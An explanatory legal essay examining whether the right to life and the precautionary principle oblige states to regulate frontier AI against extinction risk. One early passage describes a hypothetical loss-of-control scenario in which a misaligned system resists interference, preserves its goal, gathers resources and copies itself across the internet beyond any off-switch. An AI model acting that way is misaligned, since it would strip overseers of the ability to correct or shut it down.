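# States' duties under international law to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction

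## The question and the argument for a legal duty

Public international law binds states towards one another and, through human rights law, towards the people under their authority. No treaty requires states to prevent artificial intelligence from causing human extinction. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024, but the treaty has no provision aimed at extinction. States do, however, owe general duties that were not written with AI in mind, such as the duty to protect human life and the duty not to let activities on their territory seriously harm other countries. The question is whether these older duties already oblige a state to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them.

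Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the fullest argument that international law already obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction. They derive this duty from the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty about a serious or irreversible threat is no reason to postpone measures against it. They describe the companies and countries developing AI as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing ahead whatever the others do, though all would do better if all held back. Rivals in that position may never sign a treaty, so a duty under existing human rights law has the practical advantage of not requiring a new one. Existing committees and courts can also hear complaints about it.

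### The risk and where it comes from

Extinction risk is the chance that an event kills all human beings. Much of the literature uses wider terms. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) defines a global catastrophic risk as anything that could plausibly kill a tenth of the world's population, and an existential risk as anything that could cause either extinction or a drastic and permanent setback to society. The legal argument here is only about extinction. Druzin and colleagues worry most about loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. They think it could begin with developers giving a system a goal that fails to capture what they want. Staying switched on, keeping the goal unaltered and gaining resources are useful for reaching almost any goal, so a very capable system might resist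 interference without any malice towards people. It might also copy itself across the internet, so that no single switch could turn it off. Druzin and colleagues think humanity could live with a system that has the wrong goal if people can still correct it, or even with an uncontrollable one whose behaviour happens to serve human interests. They fear a system that both has the wrong goal and cannot be controlled, and they think there may be only one chance to avoid it.

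Private companies in very few countries build most frontier AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) analyses American law because so many of the leading developers are legally based in the United States. Druzin and colleagues name OpenAI and Google there, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Türk (2026), the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, complained in *HRC63*, his September speech to the Human Rights Council, that "a handful of men" held almost unlimited power over the technology. This concentration matters legally because human rights law does not yet bind companies directly. States bear the formal obligations, as *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) also notes, although those obligations include making private actors respect rights. A human rights duty about extinction can therefore reach OpenAI only through the United States and DeepSeek only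 through China.

### How states come to owe duties

A treaty binds the states that join it. The important one here is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose Article 6 protects the right to life.

Customary international law is unwritten. It binds states because they generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Lawyers call that acceptance *opinio juris*, and without it even a regular practice does not become custom. For example, states greet visiting presidents with red carpets, but no state thinks the law requires this. Rhodes and Kemp give the example of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. States now accept this prohibition as part of customary law, so it applies even to those that never joined the protocol.

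Article 38(1)(c) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (the UN's principal court) lists general principles of law as a source separate from treaty and custom. Lawyers usually identify these principles by looking for rules that national legal systems share, such as the rule that whoever causes damage by breaking an obligation must repair it. Some lawyers also accept principles that developed within the international system itself, though this is more controversial. Proving a custom requires evidence of what states do and what they believe the law requires of them, whereas someone asserting a general principle can point to domestic law, and there is a fair amount of it on precaution.

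Soft law consists of declarations, guidelines and recommendations that states or UN bodies adopt without making them binding. Examples are the Rio Declaration of 1992, which has the best-known wording of the precautionary principle, and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should avoid harming rights. Judges use soft law to interpret binding rules, but a state does not break the law merely by ignoring it. The general comments of the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, carry a lot of weight as readings of a binding treaty, but they cannot create new obligations either. Much of the evidence in this debate comes from non-binding texts like these.

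Duties also differ in what they demand. The negative side of the right to life forbids the state to kill people arbitrarily. A positive obligation requires the state to act to protect the right, including against private persons, as when a government makes landlords fit smoke alarms to protect tenants from other people's negligence. Due diligence is the standard of reasonable effort that a state must make to prevent a harm, and it gets stricter as the risk grows. An obligation of conduct requires only that effort, so a doctor who treats a patient with proper skill has met it even if the patient dies. Under an obligation of result, only the outcome counts. A courier who promises a parcel by Friday and delivers it on Saturday has broken such an obligation.

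Only an obligation of conduct is useful against extinction, because nobody would be left to bring a claim if a state breached an obligation of result. A state breaches an obligation of conduct when it fails to make the required effort, which can happen years before any harm and even if no harm follows. The Human Rights Committee takes this view of the right to life in General Comment No. 36, which accepts that a state may violate the right by neglecting a foreseeable threat, even if that threat kills no one.

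### The argument step by step

Druzin and colleagues do not number their steps, but the argument separates fairly cleanly into four premises and a conclusion.

1. **AI development carries a real but uncertain risk of human extinction.** The authors do not claim that the probability is high. They claim that it is above zero and that experts disagree about it, some of them doubting that the threat exists at all.
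2. **Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it applies beyond the environment.** The principle took shape in the 1980s in response to environmental hazards. Druzin and colleagues follow it from there into agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. They also argue that its purpose was human from the start, since the declarations behind it treat a healthy environment as a condition of human life and health.
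3. **The right to life obliges states to act on grave but uncertain threats, including private ones.** Here the authors rely on human rights bodies that have found a duty to protect people from natural disasters, waste sites and reservoirs. If a flood can trigger the duty, they reason, the threat need not come from the state, or from any human being.
4. **Existing regulation does not address this risk.** In their survey the authors find rules on matters such as privacy, fraud and consumer safety, and no law that confronts extinction directly.
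5. **Therefore states must regulate the development of AI so as to reduce the risk.**

The argument needs both the precautionary principle and the right to life, because neither would support the conclusion alone. The precautionary principle addresses missing evidence, but lawyers disagree about whether it requires states to act or only permits them to, and in many areas it would be hard to find a tribunal with jurisdiction to decide. The right to life is plainly binding, on the parties to the human rights treaties and, as custom, on all other states, but its threshold is hard to meet here. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection for people under threat from a particular man, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to life. The risk of extinction from AI does not easily fit the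 word "immediate", and critics would say the same of "real".

The authors therefore read precaution into the right to life. They argue that when a threat is large, grave and uncertain, a state that waits for proof is already failing to protect life, and they point out that the Human Rights Committee expressly endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental dangers. If that step is sound, states can't use scientific doubt about AI as an excuse for doing nothing. If it is unsound, the right to life is binding but AI may not meet its threshold, while precaution has a lower threshold but may not be binding. The argument is probably weaker at this step than at any single premise.

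The paper calls precaution a general principle, but several of the authorities it cites concern custom, which needs a different kind of proof, and its own footnotes record tribunals and scholars who disagree. A court would probably want to settle precaution's legal status before applying it. The duty does not depend on the claim that existing regulation is inadequate, which bears on whether states are in breach today. A state whose law already dealt well with extinction risk would still owe the duty and would be performing it.

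### What the authors leave open

Druzin and colleagues argue that the duty exists, but they leave the form of regulation outside their scope and invite others to work on it. They take from the European Court of Human Rights a list of what a state has to regulate in a dangerous activity (its licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision). They add that a state would have to investigate and prosecute the people responsible if an AI system carried out an attack that fell short of ending humanity. This leaves most of the policy dispute unresolved. A licensing scheme might be enough, or a state might have to limit the computing power used to train a model, or stop the most dangerous work altogether. They also say little, beyond a general duty to cooperate, about the great majority of states, which have no frontier developers to license.

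They do not always keep to this restraint. In a passage on the burden of proof, they write that states should not authorise AI products for the market until the potential adverse effects, including extinction, are "fully understood". Taken literally, this would keep every frontier model off the market, since they also quote an open letter's statement that not even the creators of these systems can understand them. They concede that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have sufficient international support. It is better to read the passage as a proposal than as part of the duty they claim to have found, and their argument does not depend on it.

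### Earlier writing and the case for a new treaty

Legal writing on AI and extinction is recent and sparse. Castel and Castel (2016), in *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence*, asked what role international law might play if machines exceeded human intelligence in every domain. They thought a ban unlikely, because the United States, China and Russia would want to stay free to develop the technology and attempts to block research have a poor record. They preferred joint development by all members of the United Nations. Superintelligence would become the "common heritage of mankind", the status that the law of the sea gives to the deep seabed, and companies would work on it under licence from an international authority.

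These were proposals about what the law should become. When Castel and Castel applied the law as it then stood to harm by autonomous machines, they met a problem of attribution. Victims would have to prove that the machine's act counted as an act of the state, which might be impossible once nobody controlled the machine. Nine years later, Druzin and colleagues avoided this problem by relying on a positive obligation, under which the wrong is the state's own failure to regulate.

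In 2019 Reinmar Nindler published an article on the United Nations' capability to manage existential risks, with a focus on AI. Druzin and colleagues cite it on the duty to investigate and prosecute. Rhodes and Kemp published the first version of their survey the same year. They concluded that international law did not directly govern the development of high-level machine intelligence. Their finding is about dedicated rules and institutions, so a general duty could still cover AI without mentioning it. In 2025 Druzin and colleagues still described the question of whether such a duty exists as a gap in the literature. Alexander and Simon have since asserted that international law already entitles people to protection by their governments from catastrophic AI harm. They base this on the rights to life and security and on cases about private violence, without relying on precaution. Their argument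 supports the existence of a duty, but it takes up about a page of a paper on another subject, and they do not discuss what happens when the threat itself is in dispute.

Most proposals for governing frontier AI look to a new agreement rather than to existing law. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, recounts that OpenAI's founders suggested a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence in 2023, and that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for internationally agreed limits on the computing power used to train a model. Türk's speech was urgent, but he asked the countries that host AI to agree on red lines and did not tell them that they were already breaking the law.

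A sceptic can build on this to argue that no duty exists. International law depends heavily on consent, and in the *Lotus* case of 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. Anyone who claims that states must regulate AI therefore has to identify the rule that requires it. If governments describe preventing extinction as something they have yet to agree on, that is evidence against *opinio juris*, and so against any customary rule specific to AI.

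The objection is serious, but it is weaker against the right to life, to which states have consented in general terms. States also negotiate detailed treaties on matters where older and broader duties already bind them. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not mention greenhouse gases, and states later concluded separate climate treaties. Yet in 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that parties to the convention must take measures against marine pollution from greenhouse gases and apply a precautionary approach in doing so.

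A new treaty could set detailed rules that a general duty could not. Finke (2026) works through one possible design in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a limit on training computation that the parties raise in steps as conditions for safe development are met. No judge could derive such a number from the right to life. But Finke also expects states to insist on a right to withdraw, and recommends four months' notice. A state cannot withdraw from customary law by giving notice, so an existing duty, if there is one, would matter most for states that refuse to sign a treaty or later leave it.

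## What the precautionary principle asks for

Legal arguments about precaution usually start from the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, states are to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities", to protect the environment. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". The principle is about the environment, and whether it binds states on AI is a separate question from what it would demand if it did.

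### The wording of Principle 15

The damage has to be serious or irreversible, and extinction is plainly both. The word "threats" is harder to apply, because the text sets no standard for how much evidence a threat requires. Druzin and colleagues treat the alarm of many leading AI experts as enough. They also quote a more usable test from a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, in which a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea looked for "plausible indications of potential risks". This test rules out pure speculation without requiring anyone to quantify the risk.

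The clause on uncertainty rules out only one reason for doing nothing. A government acts against Principle 15 if it puts off regulating until scientists agree, but not if it rejects a measure because it thinks the measure would cost too much or would not work. In 1991, when the science of climate change was less settled, small island states explained why governments should not wait for proof. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," Vanuatu's ambassador told the negotiators of the UN climate treaty. Druzin and colleagues similarly argue that conclusive evidence that an AI system is uncontrollable might arrive only after humans have lost control of it.

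A measure is cost-effective if no cheaper one achieves the same result. Suppose two measures would each halve a risk, one for $1 billion and the other for $3 billion. The cheaper one is cost-effective, but only a cost-benefit analysis can show whether halving the risk is worth $1 billion. Druzin and colleagues use this distinction to answer critics who want to weigh AI's benefits against its dangers. They cite a communication from 2000 in which the European Commission denies that proportionality can be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes another passage of it, under which officials should examine the benefits and costs of both action and inaction, with an economic analysis where feasible. The Commission therefore wants the benefits weighed, though not only in money, so the distinction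 supports their argument less than Druzin and colleagues suggest.

A measure also has to work. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the effectiveness of such approaches as uncertain and reports a consultation with 24 American experts to find the most promising ones. Treating doubt about a remedy as a lack of scientific certainty, and so no excuse for delay, seems to stretch the text too far, because the word "cost-effective" would then exclude almost nothing. It is easier to defend measures that are cheap enough to be worth trying on modest evidence, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities during training.

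Precaution differs from prevention, which deals with known risks. A government that limits a factory's mercury discharges is practising prevention, because mercury is known to be poisonous. Precaution applies when scientists accept that a harm is possible but can't say how likely it is, or when they disagree about whether the threat exists. Druzin and colleagues place extinction by AI among the threats whose existence is disputed. Both prevention and precaution can apply to a single training run. If tests show that a developer's earlier models help users write malicious software, restricting that ability is prevention, while guarding against loss of control is still precaution. Better evidence could make loss of control a known risk too, and then a state would no longer need the precautionary principle to justify acting on it.

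### Permission, duty and burden of proof

Lawyers read the precautionary principle in at least three ways, and the differences matter in practice. Suppose a company applies for a licence to train a model with ten times the computing power of any earlier one, and the government's scientific advisers disagree about whether humans could lose control of the model.

On the weakest reading, precaution permits the government to refuse the licence or attach conditions but does not oblige it to do either. James Crawford, in a textbook that Druzin and colleagues quote, wrote that the principle can justify regulation "until the risk is disproved". This permission is useful when somebody challenges the regulation. In *European Communities*, a 2001 WTO case, the Appellate Body rejected Canada's challenge to a French ban on asbestos. It held that a state may base its health policy in good faith on a "divergent,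 but qualified and respected, opinion" and need not follow the majority of scientists. Asbestos was a known carcinogen by then, so the ban was closer to prevention than to precaution, and the passage about minority opinion suits AI better. A government that refused the licence on the advice of its more worried scientists could rely on that passage if a trading partner complained.

Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge of the International Court of Justice, went further in a commentary on Principle 15. He suggested that precaution might be "potentially" an obligation to act on inconclusive evidence. The government could not then approve the application without taking precautions just because its advisers disagreed. EU case law shows roughly what this involves. In Paul Craig's summary, which Druzin and colleagues use, authorities must identify the possible harms of a new product, assess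 them against the most recent research, and act where doubt remains. The government could still license the training run if it had investigated the risk and imposed sensible conditions, such as tests at set points in training and protection of the model against theft.

Druzin and colleagues base this stronger reading partly on *Pillbox 38 (UK) Ltd v The Secretary of State for Health* (2016), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld EU rules on e-cigarettes that an e-cigarette company had challenged. The court said the EU legislature had to act once it knew of "serious scientific information alleging the existence of potential risks" from a relatively new product.

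The case offers limited support for a duty to regulate, because the company was challenging regulation that already existed and the judges did not need to decide whether the EU would have broken the law by doing nothing. The case summary by Tobacco Control Laws, *Pillbox 38 (UK) Ltd. v. Secretary of State for Health* (2016), reports only that the EU "may" act on precaution. The duty in the judgment also came from EU provisions that require a high level of health protection, which do not bind the United States or China. Druzin and colleagues also cite the mandatory "shall" in Principle 15, but the Rio Declaration is soft law, and the binding UN climate treaty of the same year uses "should" in the corresponding sentence.

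On the strictest reading of the precautionary principle, a company has to prove that its model is safe before it gets a licence. In the World Charter for Nature of 1982, the UN General Assembly declared that where potential adverse effects "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Judge Christopher Weeramantry gave the best reason for such a rule in a 1995 dissent, when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against French nuclear testing. He argued that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. Frontier AI companies fit that description well. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) criticises many AI labs for a lack of transparency about their safety measures and testing. If a regulator had to prove that a model was dangerous, it would depend on what the company chose to show it.

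States have occasionally accepted a burden of this kind. A 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea to report studies showing that the dumping would cause no hazard. The idea has much less support as a general rule, and the International Court of Justice declined to treat it as part of precaution in its *Pulp Mills* judgment of 2010.

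Sunstein remarks that everything depends on what the party with the burden of proof must show. A licensing authority that demanded proof of zero risk would be imposing a ban. Drug companies must also prove their case before selling a medicine, but regulators approve drugs with known side effects when the benefits are large enough. Sunstein takes from Richard Stewart, an environmental lawyer, a "best available technology" version of precaution that falls between a ban and unrestricted permission. The applicant may go ahead if it uses the best safeguards that exist, and is excused from them only if it shows that there is no appreciable risk. For a frontier training run, those safeguards might be the strongest containment and monitoring that any developer uses. The comparison with medicines is limited, though, because nobody can test for extinction risk the way a company tests a drug, by abandoning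 it after it harms some of the volunteers in a trial.

### Paralysis, lost benefits and the race

Sunstein's main objection is that strong versions of the principle give no guidance. By a strong version he means a rule that requires the state to regulate any scientifically plausible danger to people or the environment, however weak the evidence and however costly the controls. Regulation also creates risks, so the principle ends up "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". For example, refusing the training licence could lead to deaths if the model would have helped researchers find new drugs sooner. Sunstein thinks people miss this because losses from something new bother them more than benefits they never receive, and because they consider how bad an outcome is but not how likely it is.

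Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, including Principle 15. He calls them a truism, useful mainly against people who demand unambiguous evidence of harm. His objection therefore doesn't apply to Principle 15, but his reading weakens the case Druzin and colleagues make, since a truism requires little of governments. They need a version stronger than the one Sunstein accepts and weaker than the one he rejects. A duty to investigate the risk and take proportionate measures would fit, and it is roughly what Craig finds in the EU cases.

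Sunstein also makes an exception for catastrophes. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, and Druzin and colleagues cite it against critics of AI regulation who rely on his work. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein considers how such reasoning might apply to AI, starting from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin plausible when people can't estimate probabilities, care little about gains above a secure minimum, and face an outcome they could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner later built a precautionary principle on those conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

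The condition about gains is hard to meet for AI. Sunstein thinks that eliminating the worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He therefore supports maximin mainly where one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and the precaution does not cause extremely large losses. He also notes that earlier writers applied worst-case reasoning to genetically modified crops and nuclear power, and that those examples now look badly out of date. He still finds strong protective measures reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. Druzin and colleagues are right that this favours regulating AI, but it is advice to prudent regulators and does not establish a legal duty.

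Other critics object that precaution would sacrifice AI's benefits. John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that these benefits are certain while experts do not agree that AI threatens human existence, so regulation aimed at that threat should wait until regulators know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin warn that precaution would hold back economic growth and social progress. Principle 15 excludes the appeal to a lack of consensus, but the lost benefits are real and a government may take them into account. Waiting can also help, because new information can turn an unmeasurable uncertainty into a measurable risk, as Sunstein accepts, but the information must arrive while humans can still act on it.

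AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) makes the narrower complaint that frameworks based on precaution are a poor fit for large language models. AEI, an American think tank, prefers rules for specific applications. Such rules could deal with a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but they would do little about a model that escaped its developer's control during training, before it had any application.

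Governments may also worry that restraint would give the lead to a less careful country. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas, reports that American companies gave the Biden administration voluntary assurances in 2023, and that these "largely melted away", especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek announced its model in early 2025. Principle 15 allows this objection because it concerns effectiveness. Suppose a careful developer's training run carries a 1% risk of extinction and a careless rival's carries 2%, and that only the run that finishes first matters. If the government stops the careful developer, the risk falls to zero if the rival also stops, but rises to 2% if it doesn't. Stopping therefore reduces the overall risk only if the rival is more likely than not to stop too.

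Conditions that delay a developer by a few weeks without erasing its lead largely avoid this problem, as do agreements between the countries involved. In the *MOX Plant* case of 2001, about a British nuclear facility on the Irish Sea, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks and devise ways to deal with them. By the same reasoning, a state might have to seek cooperation on AI even where stopping alone would backfire.

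### An example with numbers

The figures here are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not forecasts. A government can license the training run now or delay it for five years. The world has 8 billion people, of whom 60 million die each year. Medical progress from the new model would prevent 5% of those deaths, or 3 million a year, so a five-year delay would lead to 15 million more deaths. The table shows the expected number of deaths the delay would prevent, which is the probability of extinction multiplied by 8 billion and by the share of the risk that the delay removes. It counts only people alive today.

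| Assumed probability of extinction | Delay removes the whole risk | Delay removes a tenth of the risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 80,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million |
| 10% | 800 million | 80 million |

The delay has the higher expected value if it prevents more than 15 million deaths in expectation. If it removes the whole risk, the break-even probability of extinction is 15 million divided by 8 billion, or about 0.19%, so the government should grant the licence at 0.01% and delay at 1% or 10%. If the delay removes only a tenth of the risk, the break-even point rises to about 1.9%, and the government should grant the licence at 1%. The medical assumption matters just as much. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, 150 million people would die during a five-year delay whom AI could have saved, and the break-even point would be about 1.9% even if the delay removed the whole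 risk.

A short delay for testing can be justified even when the long delay is not. On the original medical assumption, three months of extra testing would lead to 750,000 deaths. If the probability of extinction were 1% and the testing removed a tenth of that risk, it would prevent 8 million expected deaths. A five-year delay that reduced the risk by the same amount would cause nearly twice as many deaths as it prevented. At a probability of 0.01%, even the testing would cause more deaths than it prevented. Applying the phrase "cost-effective measures" requires this sort of comparison.

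Worst-case reasoning, or maximin, ignores probabilities. The worst outcome of granting the licence is 8 billion deaths, and the worst outcome of a fully effective delay is 15 million, so maximin favours delay in every row. It would still favour delay if the chance of extinction were one in a trillion, or less than a hundredth of one expected death. If the delay leaves any risk of extinction, maximin cannot choose between the options, because extinction is then the worst outcome of both. This is a serious defect because no realistic regulation would reduce the risk to zero.

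Sunstein's rule depends on what the government knows. If officials have good grounds for a figure such as 0.01% or 1%, they face an ordinary risk and can use cost-benefit analysis. If they know only that the probability lies between 0.01% and 10%, they can't decide by expected value, because the break-even point of 0.19% falls inside that range. Sunstein would then ask how much worse the worst case is and what would be lost by taking the precaution. Extinction would kill more than 500 times as many people as the delay, which is a strong reason for caution, but he thinks a loss like the delay's 15 million lives can defeat maximin. Under his rule, the three months of testing seem easy to justify. The five-year delay is a hard case, and he accepts that no simple rule settles hard cases.

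This reasoning becomes absurd if people can invent the probabilities. Somebody could claim that a new spreadsheet program has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, enough on paper to justify expensive controls. The program's developer could reply with an equally invented one-in-a-million chance that it will prevent extinction, and the two claims would cancel out. Maximin does even worse. Sunstein imagines a society facing as many as 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. It could spend everything it has on the first and have nothing left for serious hazards that are 90% likely.

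Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic and the law of the sea tribunal's "plausible indications" are ways to exclude such inventions. Extinction by AI passes these tests far more easily than the spreadsheet does, because many AI researchers take it seriously and can describe how it might happen. But a threat can pass them even when nobody knows whether its probability is nearer 0.01% or 1%, and in the example that difference was enough to reverse the decision.

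## Whether the precautionary principle binds states on AI

Lawyers who say that precaution is part of international law may mean that it is customary international law, that it is a general principle of law, or only that it appears in certain treaties and helps judges interpret other rules. Custom and general principles can bind the United States and China regardless of which treaties they have signed, while a treaty clause binds only the treaty's parties, and only on the treaty's subject. No treaty applies the precautionary principle to the development of frontier AI.

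### What each claim has to prove

The International Law Commission is a group of legal experts whom the UN General Assembly elects to help codify international law. Its conclusions are not binding, but courts and governments rely on them. Under its 2018 conclusions on custom, whoever asserts a customary rule must show a general practice that is widespread, representative, consistent and accepted as law. The Commission warned that a rule's appearance in many treaties does not necessarily indicate a custom. It also accepted that a custom does not bind a state that objected persistently while the custom was forming, as long as the state keeps objecting.

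The International Law Commission's work on general principles is much newer. The Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) records that the Commission adopted twelve conclusions on 27 April and the last of the commentaries on 27 July. Governments began debating the Commission's report in the General Assembly's Sixth (Legal) Committee on 26 October, according to that committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026).

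The International Law Commission's *General principles of law* (2025) requires that the "community of nations" recognize every general principle. An advocate can prove this recognition in two ways. One is to show that the principle is common to the world's legal systems, using a "wide and representative" comparison that covers different regions, and then that it is compatible with the international system. The other is to show that the community regards the principle as "intrinsic" to international law, even if it did not come from national law.

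In 2025 one member of the International Law Commission urged more caution about principles formed within the international system. Oyarzábal (2025), in *General principles of law*, reported as chair of the drafting committee that such a principle does not need the two elements of custom, which are general practice and acceptance as law. He also reported that some members worried about the role of state consent, and that members wanted the Commission to use solid examples clearly grounded in practice. The UAE Mission to the UN objected that the test makes these principles hard to tell apart from customary rules, which have to satisfy two clear requirements. For example, an advocate who cannot prove that states accept precaution as custom could call it an "intrinsic" principle and seem to need less evidence.

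A precautionary duty is easiest to prove when it comes from a treaty clause, because the state has either joined the treaty or not. Precaution can also affect how a treaty is interpreted, even if the treaty doesn't mention it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter takes into account other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. Precaution counts only if it is already such a rule, so this method of interpretation cannot be used to prove that precaution binds any state.

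### The evidence that precaution is custom

Precautionary wording appears in agreements on the ozone layer, climate change, fisheries, dumping at sea, biodiversity and persistent chemicals, but its legal effect varies. The 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks requires states to apply the precautionary approach. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety, a member "may provisionally adopt" measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The Cartagena Protocol, which deals with genetically modified organisms, allows an importing country to decide whether to admit one despite a lack of scientific certainty. The last two clauses only permit precaution, so a state that relies on them does not show that it feels bound to take it. Even a state that obeys the fisheries agreement may do so only because it joined the agreement.

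The best judicial support for a binding precautionary principle comes from the law of the sea. Companies that want to explore for minerals on the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters, need a state to sponsor them. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), sets out the sponsors' duties. Two sets of mining regulations required sponsors to apply the precautionary approach of the Rio Declaration. The chamber held that the regulations had turned a "non-binding statement" into a binding obligation, which implies that the Rio text did not bind states by itself.

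The chamber then observed that the growing number of treaties with precautionary clauses had "initiated a trend" towards making precaution part of customary law. Advocates of a binding principle often quote this sentence, but the chamber did not say that precaution had already become custom. Ten paragraphs later it described the duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment as "a general obligation under customary international law", so it was evidently willing to declare a custom when it thought one existed.

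The full tribunal returned to the subject in 2024, when a group of small island states asked it about climate change. It advised that states "must apply the precautionary approach" to marine pollution from greenhouse gases when scientific certainty is lacking. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not mention precaution, but the tribunal found the approach implicit in the convention's definition of pollution, which includes substances that are likely to cause harm as well as those that already have. The law firm Watson Farley & Williams notes that the tribunal treated the convention as a "living instrument" and read it as far as possible in harmony with outside rules. The opinion shows that judges may find a duty of precaution in a treaty that does not mention it. It provides little evidence of such a duty in customary international law, because the tribunal could reach its answer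 from the convention alone.

Trade tribunals have been more reluctant to treat precaution as binding law. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the European Communities defended a ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones by arguing that precaution was a customary rule or at least a general principle of law. The United States answered that it was not custom and was more an "approach" than a "principle", while Canada conceded only that it was an emerging principle. The WTO's Appellate Body declined to settle the question, saying that precaution "still awaits authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law, as Druzin and colleagues note. It also held that the principle could not override the normal reading of the food safety agreement. The European Communities lost because they had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment.

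Eight years later, in *EC–Biotech*, a WTO panel considered Europe's delays in approving genetically modified products. It found the legal debate "still ongoing" and knew of no authoritative decision by an international court that recognised precaution as general or customary law. The panel reported in 2006, before the two law of the sea opinions, but neither opinion gives precaution that status. In both trade cases, the Europeans used precaution to defend rules they wanted to keep. If it did not reliably protect governments that chose to regulate, it is harder to argue that it requires unwilling governments to regulate AI.

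People sometimes read too much into the choice between "approach" and "principle". The 2011 chamber noted that a standard clause in seabed contracts said "approach" in English and "principle" in French, and it did not suggest that the two versions imposed different duties. A later chapter on the law of the sea uses both terms in its title, *Precautionary Principle/Approach and the United Nations Convention*. The American position in *EC–Hormones* matters because the United States denied outright that the rule was customary law. If the rule did become custom, the United States could claim exemption as a persistent objector, and many of the leading AI developers are American. It would have to show that it had kept up the objection, and an objection made in a dispute about beef might not cover every other subject. Even so, the possibility of an American exemption makes custom a weak basis for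 a precautionary duty to regulate AI.

Respected scholars think that precaution has become customary international law. Owen McIntyre and Thomas Mosedale argued in 1997 that it already had, and the leading textbook by Philippe Sands, Jacqueline Peel and their co-authors finds enough state practice for "a strong argument" that it has. The claim is at least arguable for environmental threats, but states have almost no practice of treating precaution about AI as a legal requirement. Druzin and colleagues quote a British deputy prime minister who wanted the risk of extinction to be a global priority, and a Chinese delegate who called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable". These statements are evidence that governments take the risk seriously, but neither official said that the law already required precaution.

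### The evidence for a general principle

An advocate of precaution as a general principle of law would start with the many countries whose law includes it. India's Supreme Court declared it part of Indian law in 1996, in a case about pollution from tanneries, and France put it into a constitutional charter on the environment in 2005. Druzin and colleagues mention that the United States and the European Union have adopted it. Two examples fall far short of the wide comparison that the International Law Commission requires. Somebody could probably assemble an adequate one, but the Indian and French rules are about the environment, and a comparison built from rules like them would prove only an environmental principle.

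The other condition, compatibility with the international system, should be easy to meet. Oyarzábal explains that a national principle qualifies if it can serve a regulatory function internationally. Fisheries agreements already apply precaution to states' catch limits when the size of the stock is unknown.

European Union law applies the precautionary principle beyond environmental policy. In *Artegodan*, decided in 2002, manufacturers of appetite suppressants challenged a European Commission order that took their drugs off the market. The EU treaty mentioned precaution only under environmental policy, but the court held that the principle also applied to health and consumer safety. It defined precaution as a general principle that requires authorities to take appropriate measures against potential risks to health, safety and the environment, and to put protecting them ahead of economic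 interests. The manufacturers still won, partly because the Commission had no power to order the withdrawal.

*Artegodan* is the best model for a judge who wants to extend precaution to AI, because the court took a principle written for one field and applied it to another where the reasons for it were equally good. As in *Pillbox 38*, however, the judges relied on EU rules, which do not bind the United States or China. The International Law Commission leaves open whether there are general principles "with a limited scope of application", and a principle of EU law would be one of these at most. In a worldwide comparison, it would count as good evidence from one region.

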